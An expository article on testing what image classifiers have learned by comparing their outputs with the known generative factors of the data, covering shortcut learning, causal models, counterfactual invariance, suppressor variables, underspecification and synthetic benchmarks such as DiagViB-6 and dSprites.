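# Checking what a neural classifier has learned against the known generative factors of its data

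## What is compared with what

A neural classifier is a network that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers train it on examples that carry the correct class, called the label, and then test it on further examples from the same source. They usually report the test accuracy, which is the share of test examples where the output matches the label. Test accuracy doesn't show which property of the image the network relied on, and that property can be the wrong one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

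Besides inputs and labels, some datasets record the shape, colour and position of the object, the age of the patient, or the settings of the simulator that rendered the scene. A generative factor, or factor for short, is a property like these that varies across examples and helps determine what the input looks like. Knowing the factors makes it possible to check what a classifier relies on as well as how often it is right.

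### Squares and circles

Suppose a program draws one object per image, a square or a circle with equal probability, and a network has to output the shape. In 95% of the images, squares are red and circles are blue. In the other 5%, the program swaps the colours. We can compare a network that uses only colour, and so outputs "square" for anything red, with a network that uses only shape.

| Image | Share in the original data | Share with random colours | Colour-reading network | Shape-reading network |
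|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 47.5% | 25% | right | right |
| Blue circle | 47.5% | 25% | right | right |
| Blue square | 2.5% | 25% | wrong | right |
| Red circle | 2.5% | 25% | wrong | right |

The colour-reading network scores 95% on new images from the same program, but 50%, which is chance level, when the program picks colours at random. The shape-reading network scores 100% on both sets of images.

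A score of 95% doesn't by itself show that a network reads colour, because nobody knows beforehand what score a shape-reading network would reach. A network that reads shape but misjudges one image in twenty, whatever its colour, also scores 95%, and it keeps that score when the colours become random. If colour had matched shape in every image, the colour-reading network would have scored 100% too. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point with pictures of stars and moons. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location all correctly classify both the training images and test images of the same kind, so no test on such images can distinguish between them. The simple network they trained used location, and its accuracy fell to chance on images where location no longer matched the category.

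Ordinary training does little to steer a network away from colour. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, attribute this to training that minimises the error averaged over all examples. They group examples by class and by value of the misleading attribute, which gives the four rows of the table in the example. The bottom two rows make up only 5% of the training images, so a network can fail on all of them while raising the average error only slightly. If colour is easier to learn than shape, the network will tend to rely on colour. Accuracy on the worst group reveals the problem, since it is 0% for the colour-reading network, but computing it requires knowing the colour of every test image.

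### A second ground truth

The label gives the correct output for an image. The factors are a second ground truth that describes the image's content property by property, so one can score the same outputs against each factor in turn. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) base their experimental method on this idea in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They give every factor the same number of values, L, and test the network on a balanced set that contains all combinations equally often. The accuracy for a factor is the share of images on which the output equals that factor's value. A network with an accuracy of 1 for one factor must have an accuracy of 1/L for all the others, since in a balanced set their values match the output only by chance. In the example, L is 2, and the colour-reading network scores 100% against colour and 50% against shape. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*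 (2023) recommends much the same procedure and adds that it requires labels for each candidate property.

The comparison involves how the data were generated, what the designers expected, and what the network does, which are easy to confuse. In the example, a program generated the images and tied colour to shape in 95% of them. The designers expected the network to rely on shape, so shape is the intended factor. The label here is itself one of the factors, as is often the case in such tests. What the network does has to be tested.

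The 95% agreement between colour and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but need not hold where people use the classifier. It is spurious even if no network ever exploits it. A decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation, such as classifying by colour, is a shortcut. Relying on a shortcut is also commonly called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to its questioners' facial expressions.

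Definitions of a spurious correlation vary. Ye and colleagues reserve the term for attributes that occur in more than one class, as red does in the example. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, object that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious, because a colour that matched the shape in every image would be just as spurious. That seems right, and ordinary testing helps least when the correlation is perfect. They count as spurious any correlation between the target and a feature irrelevant to the intended task. Some of these correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do live near water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when every waterbird photograph in a dataset bears a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does.

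Under either definition, the designers must choose the intended factor before the check can give a result, because the data don't determine it. If they want to sort bird photographs by habitat, for example, the network should rely on the background, and the bird is the spurious feature.

### The example as a causal model

A structural causal model specifies exactly how the data came about. It is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its causes and independent noise. Its graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the example of squares and circles, a fair coin sets the shape. The colour is the usual one for that shape with probability 0.95 and the other one otherwise. The label equals the shape. The image is a function of shape, colour and some noise, such as the exact position of the object, and the classifier's output is a function of the image.

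```
label ◄── shape ─────► image ──► output
            │            ▲
            └─► colour ──┘
```

Colour predicts the label only because shape causes both, so no arrow runs from colour to label. Statisticians call a common cause like shape a confounder. Steinmann and colleagues draw their bird example the same way, with the bird's characteristics causing both its habitat and its class.

An intervention sets a factor to a chosen value instead of observing the value it happens to have. Setting colour to red is written do(colour = red). Among the images that happen to be red, 95% show squares. After do(colour = red), the program paints every object red regardless of its shape, so only 50% of the images show squares. Picking colours at random is also an intervention. It removes the spurious correlation between shape and colour and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

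Interventions also give a precise meaning to the claim that a network uses a factor. A network uses a factor if changing it, while holding the other factors fixed, changes the output. To test for colour, the program that drew a red square can draw the same square in blue. The new image is a counterfactual input, a version of an example in which one factor has changed and the rest are meant to stay the same. If the output changes to "circle", the network uses colour. With a photograph, the other factors are less certain to stay the same. An editing tool that recolours an object may also blur its outline. The output might then change because of the blur, which is a side effect of the edit, meaning an unwanted change in another factor.

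When researchers cannot edit the inputs, they can sometimes use a conditional independence test instead, which checks statistically whether two variables remain associated when a third is held fixed. For example, they can compare the classifier's outputs for red squares with its outputs for the few blue squares in the data. If the output still varies with colour, shape cannot be the explanation, because all of these inputs are squares.

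A factor is encoded if an analyst can read it from the network's internal activations, which are the numbers that its inner units compute for a given image. A network can encode a factor, such as colour, even if its output does not depend on it.

### Truth about the data, not about the network

A record of the factors, even a complete one, describes only the data. The graph above is the same for the colour-reading network and the shape-reading one. The two networks compute different functions from image to output, and the way the data were made does not determine which function a network learns. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two notions of ground truth: the features that the data-generating process makes responsible for the label, and the features that actually influence the model's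 prediction, including spurious ones. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) criticises some researchers for judging explanation methods against a ground truth taken from the dataset, since nothing guarantees that the model learned what the dataset contains.

So a further step is always necessary, and correlating the factors with the output is not enough. In the original data, the colour-reading network's output matches the shape in 95% of images, a correlation of 0.9, even though shape has no influence on the output.

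Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network small enough that the pattern it had learned could be read from its weights. The network had to tell noisy images of a box from noisy images of a cross, and its single filter of 3 by 2 pixels forced it to pick one small pattern. Seven patterns of that size appear in every box and in no cross, and any of them suffices for the task. After training on 10,000 images, the network reached a test accuracy of 1.0. Each of the seven patterns explained at least 97.8% of the variance in the output, so correlation alone would suggest that all seven mattered, but the filter's weights matched exactly one. A network of practical size has far too many weights to inspect this way, so other methods are needed to find out which features of the data it uses.

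### Where knowledge of the factors comes from

The factors are known most reliably when a program generates the inputs, because the program sets each factor before the image exists. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2020) formalizes this as drawing the factor values from one distribution, then drawing the observation from a second distribution that depends on those values. Anyone who controls both steps can intervene on any factor. The image generator in *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai et al., 2021) works this way with six factors: position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture. It divides continuous factors into classes, so that "red" covers hues from 345° to 15°, and it can produce 54,000 combinations of classes.

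Even when a program records the factors of the images it generates, identical images can have different recorded values. Scimeca and colleagues found this in dSprites, a public dataset of simple shapes in all combinations of five factors. A square rotated by 90° looks the same, for example, but has a different orientation value. The researchers had to merge such values before they could use orientation as a factor.

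Other factors are measured on the finished image. Reimers and colleagues, for example, treat the symmetry of a skin lesion as a factor in medical photographs. Measurement extends the check to real data, but it does not let researchers intervene on one factor alone. Making a lesion less symmetric requires redrawing much of it, which also changes its area, mean colour and border length.

People can also annotate each example, or copy the value from a record such as a patient file. This works for properties that no one has a formula for, but someone has to choose the categories. UTKFace, a face dataset that Scimeca and colleagues also used, labels each of its 33,488 images with age, gender and ethnicity, and its five ethnicity values include "Others".

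Where annotation is too expensive, another model can infer the factors. Ye and colleagues describe a method that uses a small annotated sample to estimate the groups of the remaining training examples. Other models search for factors without any annotation. Mistakes by the model that infers the factors affect the comparison, as do errors in measurements and annotations.

### The check among other ways of finding shortcuts

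When the factors are available, researchers can investigate what a network uses in several ways. They can train networks on synthetic data with correlations they choose, change one factor of an input and measure the output, or run conditional independence tests on labelled real data. They can also read factors from the network's activations and compare factors with explanations of its outputs. If the factors are missing, researchers may first use a learned model to recover them.

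These kinds of evidence overlap with the larger body of work on shortcut detection. In their survey, Steinmann and colleagues sort detection methods into four classes. Each class depends on an assumption that, according to them, its users rarely state.

- Methods based on model utility assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the intended features, and often that some examples lack the shortcut. One of them trains a deliberately weak network and treats whatever it manages to learn as suspect.
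- Perturbation methods alter the data and watch the performance, for example by removing one band of spatial frequencies at a time from the images. Most need an expert to choose alterations that ought not to matter.
- Explanation methods produce heatmaps of the pixels that influenced an output, or similar displays, and usually leave it to a person to decide whether the highlighted features are legitimate.
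- Causal methods estimate the effect of a feature from interventional data, from a causal graph, or from data gathered in several environments. Such data and graphs are often hard to come by.

Checks against known factors fall into several categories of this classification. Recolouring a square is a perturbation, while comparing red squares with blue ones is a causal method. Scoring outputs against each factor resembles the utility methods but does not assume that shortcuts are easy to learn. These checks differ from other methods because the candidate factors are named and their values known before the test begins. People can therefore judge which factors are legitimate once, in advance, instead of image by image. The survey regards this human judgement as a bottleneck for most detection methods.

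Checking a network against a list of known factors can miss a shortcut through an unlisted one. A person who looks through heatmaps may notice a photographer's tag that nobody had thought to record, but the tag would not appear in a table of shapes and colours. Scimeca and colleagues may have run into this problem when they trained networks on UTKFace, using faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label perfectly. The networks scored 100% on new faces of the same kind, but none of the three factors could account for that score when tested separately. The researchers suspect a further shortcut for which the dataset has no label. However, a network that weighs the three factors together would also score below 100% on each, so the single-factor scores are consistent with either explanation.

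## What a match or mismatch can mean in theory

A classifier that has learned its task well usually can't copy the causal graph of the data. In the example of squares and circles, the program chooses a shape and then draws the image, whereas the network receives the image and has to infer the shape. Before comparing the network with the graph, designers have to decide what a well-trained network should look like.

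### From the image back to the label

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call prediction causal when the input causes the label and anticausal when the label causes the input. Their example of anticausal prediction is classifying handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the hand movement that leaves the image. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, regard most machine learning tasks as anti-causal. Some tasks mix both directions. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) gives the example of predicting a disease from risk factors, which cause it, and diagnostic tests, which show its effects.

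The way a 7 turns into an image doesn't depend on how often people write sevens, but the best guess about an ambiguous scrawl does. Bayes' rule gives

P(label | image) = P(image | label) × P(label) / P(image).

Suppose writing a 1 and writing a 7 are equally likely to produce a particular scrawl, but ones are nine times as common as sevens in the data. The scrawl then has a 90% chance of being a 1. A network trained on these data should learn that probability, although nothing in the process of writing the digit corresponds to it.

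A spurious factor can enter the calculation in the same way. Suppose some of the squares and circles are blurry, and one blurry outline is four times as likely to come from a circle as from a square. The object is red, and red is 19 times as common among squares as among circles (95% against 5%). The odds are then 19 to 4 in favour of a square, a probability of about 83%. No arrow runs from colour to label, but the most accurate classifier for these data still uses colour whenever the outline is unclear. If every outline is sharp, a classifier can reach the same accuracy with or without colour.

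### Four claims about expected features

Someone who reports that a network learned the expected features may be making any of four claims.

- The factor is encoded. Even the colour-reading network might encode shape, because its early layers may preserve outlines that its output ignores.
- The factor is used, at least for some images.
- No unintended factor is used. Changing the colour, the position or anything else outside the designers' intention leaves every output as it was.
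- The factors are combined as expected. The designers might accept a network that falls back on colour when the outline is blurry. A network that lets colour overrule a sharp outline uses the same two factors in the wrong way.

Evidence for one claim often gives little support to the others. The second and third also differ in how much evidence they need. One pair of images that differ only in shape and receive different outputs is enough to show that a network uses shape, but no number of unchanged outputs can prove that it never uses colour. A test of colour also doesn't show whether the network uses position.

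### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) state the third claim exactly, for one factor at a time, in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let X be the input, Y the label and Z a factor that should not matter. Let X(z) be the input that would have resulted if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for all values z and z', f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) with probability one.

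Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each example, so they can't be used to check this definition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore prove that an invariant classifier must satisfy a statistical independence condition in the observed data. The condition depends on how the data were generated. Here ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

| Causal structure | What invariance implies |
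|---|---|
| The label causes the input | f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y |
| The input causes the label; Y and Z may have a hidden common cause, but there is no selection | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| The input causes the label; there may be selection on Y and Z, but no common cause, and the association is purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y |

Selection means that an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on the label Y and on Z. An association is purely spurious if the rest of the input adds no information about Y once we know Z and the part of the input that Z doesn't influence.

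The squares and circles illustrate the anticausal case. The output of the shape-reading network correlates with colour, simply because shape does. Among the squares alone, its output is "square" whatever the colour. A test that ignored the label would fail this faultless network. (Here shape causes colour, while Veitch and colleagues assume a common cause or selection, but the same independence follows.)

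When the input causes the label, holding the label fixed can be misleading. Veitch and colleagues use the example of product reviews, where a review's text influences how many readers vote it helpful, and its sentiment should not affect the prediction. Suppose that book reviews are more upbeat and also collect more votes. A classifier that judges only the quality of the writing is invariant to sentiment, and its output may be unrelated to sentiment across all reviews. Among reviews with many votes, however, a badly written one probably got its votes because it is about a book, so it is probably upbeat. Holding the label fixed has therefore created an association between quality and sentiment that does not come from the classifier.

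The distinction also mattered when Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers. They altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon clothing reviews to carry information about an irrelevant variable, then trained the language model BERT to predict the review scores, a task in which the label causes the text. During training they penalised dependence on that variable, either given the label or overall. They then switched the variable in each review and counted how often the predicted label flipped. The penalty that matched the causal structure reduced the rate to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for the other penalty. In a second experiment on unaltered reviews, where the label was the product category, the mismatched penalty made the classifiers more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives.

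The independence is a necessary condition only if the assumed graph is right. If red objects also tended to be large, for a reason unrelated to shape, a network that relied on size and ignored colour would fail the test for colour. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their theorem assumes that no other common cause links the factor to the part of the input it doesn't influence.

### Passing the test without being invariant

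A classifier can also satisfy the right independence condition and still use the factor. Independence describes the distribution of outputs over many examples, so it does not imply invariance, which requires the output for each example to stay the same when the factor changes. Suppose independent fair coin flips determine whether each object is red or blue and whether its background is dark or light. A network outputs "square" for red objects on dark backgrounds and blue objects on light ones, and "circle" for the rest. It labels half of the red objects and half of the blue ones "square", so its output is independent of colour. Yet recolouring any object flips the output. Training would be very unlikely to produce a network that did this on every image, because it would be right only half the time, but an accurate network could do it on the few images that are difficult for it to classify.

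Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use a similar construction in their proofs and show that the problem is general. For a non-constant classifier with two classes, no set of independence conditions bounds how often the output would stay the same if the factor changed. Failing an independence test can therefore refute invariance, provided the graph is right, but passing one doesn't show that the classifier is even approximately invariant. Veitch and colleagues did find in their experiments that the matching penalty reduced sensitivity. This is compatible with the proof, which covers every possible classifier, because trained networks may rarely be ones that pass the test while remaining far from invariant.

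Exact invariance may also be too strict a requirement. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that use no variable the factor influences. If the factor influences every variable in the input, only constant functions remain, and these are useless as classifiers. The program that draws squares and circles is an exception, because it can recolour an object without changing its outline. In a photograph, a change of lighting affects all the pixels and can wash out part of the outline. For photographs, it makes more sense to measure how often the output changes than to require that it never does.

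In practice, conditioning on the label also requires large samples because it splits the data, as Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*. Of 10,000 images in the running example, only about 250 are blue squares.

### Using a factor unrelated to the label

The third claim treats every unintended factor as a fault, and a factor with no relation to the label looks like the clearest case of one. A small calculation shows otherwise. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let n be a random number from a standard normal distribution. The network receives two inputs:

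x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n.

x₁ could be the brightness of an object that is either light or dark, and x₂ the brightness of the wall behind it. The lighting n raises or lowers both. A classifier that outputs the sign of x₁ errs only when the lighting pushes x₁ past zero, so it is right with probability P(n > −1), about 84%. A classifier that subtracts the wall's brightness is always right, because x₁ − x₂ equals y, even though x₂ is independent of y and can't predict the label by itself.

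Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, analyse an equivalent example and argue that it casts doubt on the notion of a model using a feature. They expect suppressors to be common in real data. For example, blood pressure may predict a disease while age alone does not. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model can predict the disease better by correcting for age. They suggest that lighting or weather could be suppressors in images.

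A linear model can give a suppressor a larger weight, in magnitude, than the informative input if the suppressor's noise has a small enough standard deviation. Haufe and colleagues calculate the weights for a version of the example where the two inputs share only part of their noise. The best linear classifier gives the suppressor −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative input, where c is the correlation between the two noise terms, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative input and the suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes cases where the suppressor's weight is more than twice as large as the other.

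Whether the accurate classifier in the example "uses" an irrelevant factor depends on what one changes. Turning up the lighting raises x₁ and x₂ equally, so their difference stays the same and this classifier is counterfactually invariant to lighting. The classifier that uses only the object measurement, x₁, is not invariant to lighting, even though it doesn't use the wall measurement, x₂. Repainting the wall changes x₂ but not x₁. If the new paint adds 1.5 to x₂, the difference becomes −0.5 for light objects and −2.5 for dark ones. The accurate classifier then outputs −1 every time and is right for only half of the objects.

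A statistical test on the original data would not have detected the problem, because the output there equals y and so is independent of the wall's brightness. Veitch and colleagues mention this as one way independence can mislead, when the graph omits a common cause of the factor and the rest of the input, in this case the lighting. Correcting for the wall is sensible as long as all walls have the same paint, but can cause errors when the paint varies.

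Researchers disagree about whether an explanation of the network should mention x₂. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically dependent on the label. By that definition x₂ is unimportant, although it raises the accuracy from 84% to 100%. Haufe and colleagues defend such a requirement because people told that a feature is important tend to assume it is associated with the label. The definition is useful for studying the data, but someone who wants to predict when a network will fail needs to know about the wall.

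Designers need to know whether the network extracts information from the factor or removes the factor's influence from other inputs. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The weight may use an association between the attribute and work performance, or it may cancel the attribute's effect on another input. The weights alone can't show which, since the same weights do different things when the inputs are independent. Interpreting the network therefore partly depends on knowing how the factors are related in the data.

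### Rules from neuroimaging

Brain researchers met this problem when they trained classifiers to tell from recorded brain activity what a person had seen or was about to do. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out which causal conclusions such classifiers allow. An encoding model predicts brain activity from the experimental condition, and a decoding model predicts the condition from brain activity. (This use of "encoding" is unrelated to whether a network encodes a factor.) A feature of the activity is relevant for encoding if it varies with the condition, and relevant for decoding if it still helps identify the condition when all the other features are available.

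For experiments in which a stimulus comes before the brain activity, combining the two gives these rules:

| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | Conclusion about the feature |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | an effect of the stimulus, direct or indirect |
| yes | no | an indirect effect of the stimulus |
| no | yes | not an effect, but provides "brain state context" |
| no | no | neither an effect nor context |

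These experiments have the same structure as anticausal classification, with the stimulus in place of the label and the brain features in place of measured factors. The wall's brightness belongs in the third row because it doesn't vary with the label but helps recover the label from the object's brightness. Other researchers had called such features confounds. Weichwald and colleagues reject the name because it suggests that the features spoil the analysis, when in fact they reveal something about the causal structure.

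The second row covers the opposite case, a factor that depends on the label but that a good classifier doesn't need. Weichwald and colleagues found an example in their own data from 18 people who were told either to rest or to plan an arm movement. Brain rhythms in the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex responded to the instruction only through other brain processes. Similarly, if a network already has an exact outline, the number of corners adds nothing. Designers who listed corners as an intended factor might find that the network ignores them, which would not be a defect.

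The conclusions are weaker when brain activity comes before the condition, as when a decoder predicts a movement from the activity that precedes it. A feature that is relevant in both senses may then cause the movement or only share a hidden cause with it. In either setting, the rules describe what an ideal decoder would need. They assume that no two influences cancel each other out and that the researcher detects every dependence correctly. A trained network may use a redundant factor or fail to use a helpful one, so the rules are best for forming an expectation, and researchers need a separate test to find out what a particular network does.

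### Which version of a factor

A check can't determine which of several equivalent forms of a factor a network uses. Reimers and colleagues note that any function of X is also a function of exp(X), because taking the logarithm recovers X. The same holds for any invertible transformation, meaning one that can be undone without loss. If a network depends on the side length of a square, it also depends on the area, and no experiment on its outputs could show that it "really" uses one of the two. This is harmless for a single factor, because the conclusion is about the information the network uses, which is the same whether we call it side length or area.

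The choice of which factors to record matters more when there are several. Suppose a network classifies rectangles by whether they are wider than they are tall. One researcher records width and height and finds that the network uses both. Another records area and the ratio of width to height, and finds that the network uses the ratio and ignores the area. Both findings are correct, even though each pair of factors can be calculated from the other. They differ because each researcher varies one factor while holding the other in the pair fixed. Widening a rectangle at a fixed height changes the ratio and can therefore change the classification, but enlarging it at a fixed ratio cannot.

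Whether a network is judged to use few factors, or only the intended ones, therefore depends partly on which factors are listed. When a program sets the factors, its settings provide a natural list, though another program could have drawn the same images from different settings. If a learned model has to find the factors instead, there are no such settings to provide a list.

### Equal accuracy, different factors

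Even with a fixed list and a correct graph, the data may not determine which factors a network will use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They distinguish this from structural failure, where the most accurate predictor has to exploit a spurious correlation. The squares and circles with blurry outlines are an example of structural failure. If the outlines are sharp and colour always matches shape, the problem is underspecified. The task of telling boxes from crosses was also underspecified, because any of seven patterns would have been enough to separate them.

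Predictors that use genetic data can be deliberately built to rely on different factors. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that they are nearly interchangeable as inputs. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye, each using a different set of variants to represent the groups that occur together. The models performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Their performance varied much more on non-British participants, and a model's rank in one population barely predicted its rank in the other (a correlation of 0.135).

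Neural networks with nearly equal test accuracy can process images differently, even if no one designed them to. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photographs of ImageNet and varied only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The larger spread on pixelated images shows that the copies process images differently, but it doesn't identify which factors are responsible.

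Their experiment with BERT comes closer to identifying one. They trained 100 networks to rate how similar two sentences are, again varying only the seeds. To measure reliance on gender, they compared how similar each network rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. They then correlated the differences with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the networks, although all matched human similarity ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90.

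The result of a check therefore applies only to the network that was checked. A retrained copy needs its own check, even if the data, architecture and test accuracy are the same. Finding the same factors in several copies is some evidence that the training procedure favours them. However, D'Amour and colleagues point out that their own method, which retrains with new seeds, reaches only some of the equally accurate solutions.

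## Networks trained on data whose factors are all set by the experimenter

An experimenter who generates the training images decides how strongly each factor goes with the label. If a network then relies on colour, the experimenter knows exactly which correlation made that possible and which other factors the network could have used. The experiment has four steps:

1. Choose the factors and their values, and write a program that renders an image from any combination of them.
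2. Generate training images in which some other factor goes with the intended one, either always or in a fixed share of cases.
3. Train the network as usual, and confirm on new images with the same correlation that it has learned the task.
4. Test it on images in which the correlation no longer holds, and tabulate its outputs against each factor.

The images in the last step form a decorrelated test set. It may contain every combination of factor values equally often, or only conflict images, in which two factors indicate different classes.

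### Reading the errors

Suppose a network learns to tell squares from circles on images where every square is red and every circle is blue. The experimenter then tests it on 250 images of each combination and gets these (invented) results:

| Test images | Output "square" | Output "circle" |
|---|---|---|
| 250 red squares | 248 | 2 |
| 250 blue circles | 1 | 249 |
| 250 red circles | 215 | 35 |
| 250 blue squares | 30 | 220 |

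Adding up the rows gives a cross-tabulation of each factor against the output:

| Factor value | Output "square" | Output "circle" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 463 | 37 |
| Blue | 31 | 469 |
| Square | 278 | 222 |
| Circle | 216 | 284 |

The network's output agreed with colour on 93.2% of the images and with shape on 56.2%. On the conflict images alone, it gave the right shape only 13% of the time. A network that guessed on the new combinations would score about 50%, so this is strong evidence that the network followed colour. Shape still had some influence, because the output was "square" for 99% of the red squares but for only 86% of the red circles.

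With two classes, a wrong answer can't show which of several rival factors the network followed, since all of them may predict the same wrong class. Using more values for each factor solves this. Scimeca and colleagues give the example of a network trained on images in which colour, shape and size always change together, so that each factor alone predicts classes 1, 2 and 3. A small blue triangle combines a size from class 1, a shape from class 2 and a colour from class 3, so the network's answer shows which factor it followed.

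Conflict images force a choice between factors, which can exaggerate how much a network relies on one of them. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) therefore adds test images with one factor suppressed. A network that classifies by the texture laid over an object when the two conflict may still recognise the object once the texture is faint.

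### Shortcuts with and without counterexamples

In the example, nothing in the training data penalises a network for using colour. Real datasets usually contain some counterexamples, and Eulig and colleagues designed DiagViB-6 to vary these separately from the shortcut. They call a factor that predicts the label a shortcut opportunity, and any training example that breaks the correlation a generalization opportunity.

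Each DiagViB-6 image shows a coloured, textured handwritten digit on a grey background. For each experiment, the researchers pick two of the six factors and three classes of each, such as three digits and three hues. The network has to output the class of one of these two factors, the target, while the other four vary at random. The classes of the two chosen factors form nine combinations, and the studies differ in which of them appear in training.

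| Study | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | all nine combinations equally often | the same |
| No counterexamples | three combinations, pairing each target class with one class of the other factor | the other six |
| New combinations | those three plus one, two or three more | combinations absent from training |
| One class tied | one target class always has the same partner, and the other two mix freely | the tied class with other partners |
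| Rare exceptions | all nine, with 5%, 10% or 20% of each target class breaking the pairing | the rare combinations |

The researchers ran all 30 ordered pairs of factors, with five random selections of classes for each and 43,740 training images per run. They compared nine models. Five were standard convolutional networks trained from scratch: AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, a wide ResNet and DenseNet-161. The others were a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a method meant to remove shortcuts automatically, and two models built on autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images.

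Without a shortcut, ResNet-18 identified texture 62% of the time and every other factor at least 99% of the time. When two factors always went together, which one it learned depended on the pair. For example, it learned digit shape rather than texture, even when the researchers regarded texture as the target. Position served as a shortcut for every other factor, while texture never served as one.

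The accuracies for a pair of factors also tended to add up to one, so a network that ignored hue when trained to classify shape would fail when trained to classify hue. This is expected because, when the two factors are perfectly paired, both tasks have the same training set, and nothing in it shows which factor the label stands for. The tasks differ only in how the test answers are scored.

Rare exceptions helped a great deal. When digit shape always went with hue, ResNet-18 got none of the conflict images right, but with 5% exceptions (about 2,200 training images) it got 98% right. With 10% or more, only texture remained vulnerable to shortcuts. Training on the running example's red squares and blue circles, with 5% of the colours swapped, would therefore not necessarily produce a network that classifies by colour. Once a network has learned everything else, it can reduce its average error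 further only by getting the swapped images right.

Adding new combinations helped much less. For scale paired with hue, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 1% to 19%, 42% and 53% as the researchers added one, two and three combinations. For other pairs, such as shape with position, the network still relied on the shortcut when six of the nine combinations were present.

In the study with one tied class, networks mostly didn't learn from the other classes to ignore the tied factor. Eulig and colleagues illustrate the situation with school buses. If all school buses are yellow and other vehicles come in every colour, a network might learn from the other vehicles that colour doesn't matter, and then recognise a red bus. Compared with training without counterexamples, accuracy on the tied class improved by 27 percentage points for lightness in ResNet-18, with a standard deviation of 21,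 and by 2 points or less for the other factors. The rule "yellow means bus, otherwise look at the shape" fits all the training images, so training doesn't penalise it, even though the other vehicles vary in colour.

### When every factor predicts the label

If several factors each predict the label perfectly, the data can't explain why a network relies on one rather than another. Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network on such data: a plain feedforward network, a 20-layer ResNet, and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information across them. The images were the simple shapes of dSprites, with colour added as a factor, and there were three classes.

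All three networks relied mainly on colour. The predictions of the feedforward network and the transformer matched colour on nearly 100% of the balanced test images and matched the other factors at the chance level of one in three. The ResNet also relied somewhat on scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the set of predictive factors, the networks relied on scale. On the faces of UTKFace, no factor dominated to the same degree, but ethnicity ranked first, followed by gender and then age. The rankings varied little over ten runs with different starting weights, so retrained copies of a network can rely most on the same factor, at least when one factor is much easier to learn.

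Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by how complex a function each factor requires. The formal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, which nobody can compute in general. As a substitute, they looked for the smallest version of their ResNet that could learn to name a factor with less than 1% error on the training set:

| Factor | Parameters needed |
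|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

The explanation draws on earlier theory that a network with random parameters computes a function f with probability at most about 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants. On this theory, simple functions occupy far more of the parameter space, so training is more likely to end in one. To test this, the researchers took networks that already classified by a given factor, disturbed their weights, and retrained them on data where all factors predicted the label. Networks that classified by colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while those that classified by shape, scale or orientation gradually switched to colour.

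The complexities match the ranking, but a random order of four factors would match one time in 24. All the parameter counts also come from one family of networks. The retraining experiment supports the explanation more directly, although shape came ahead of scale in it.

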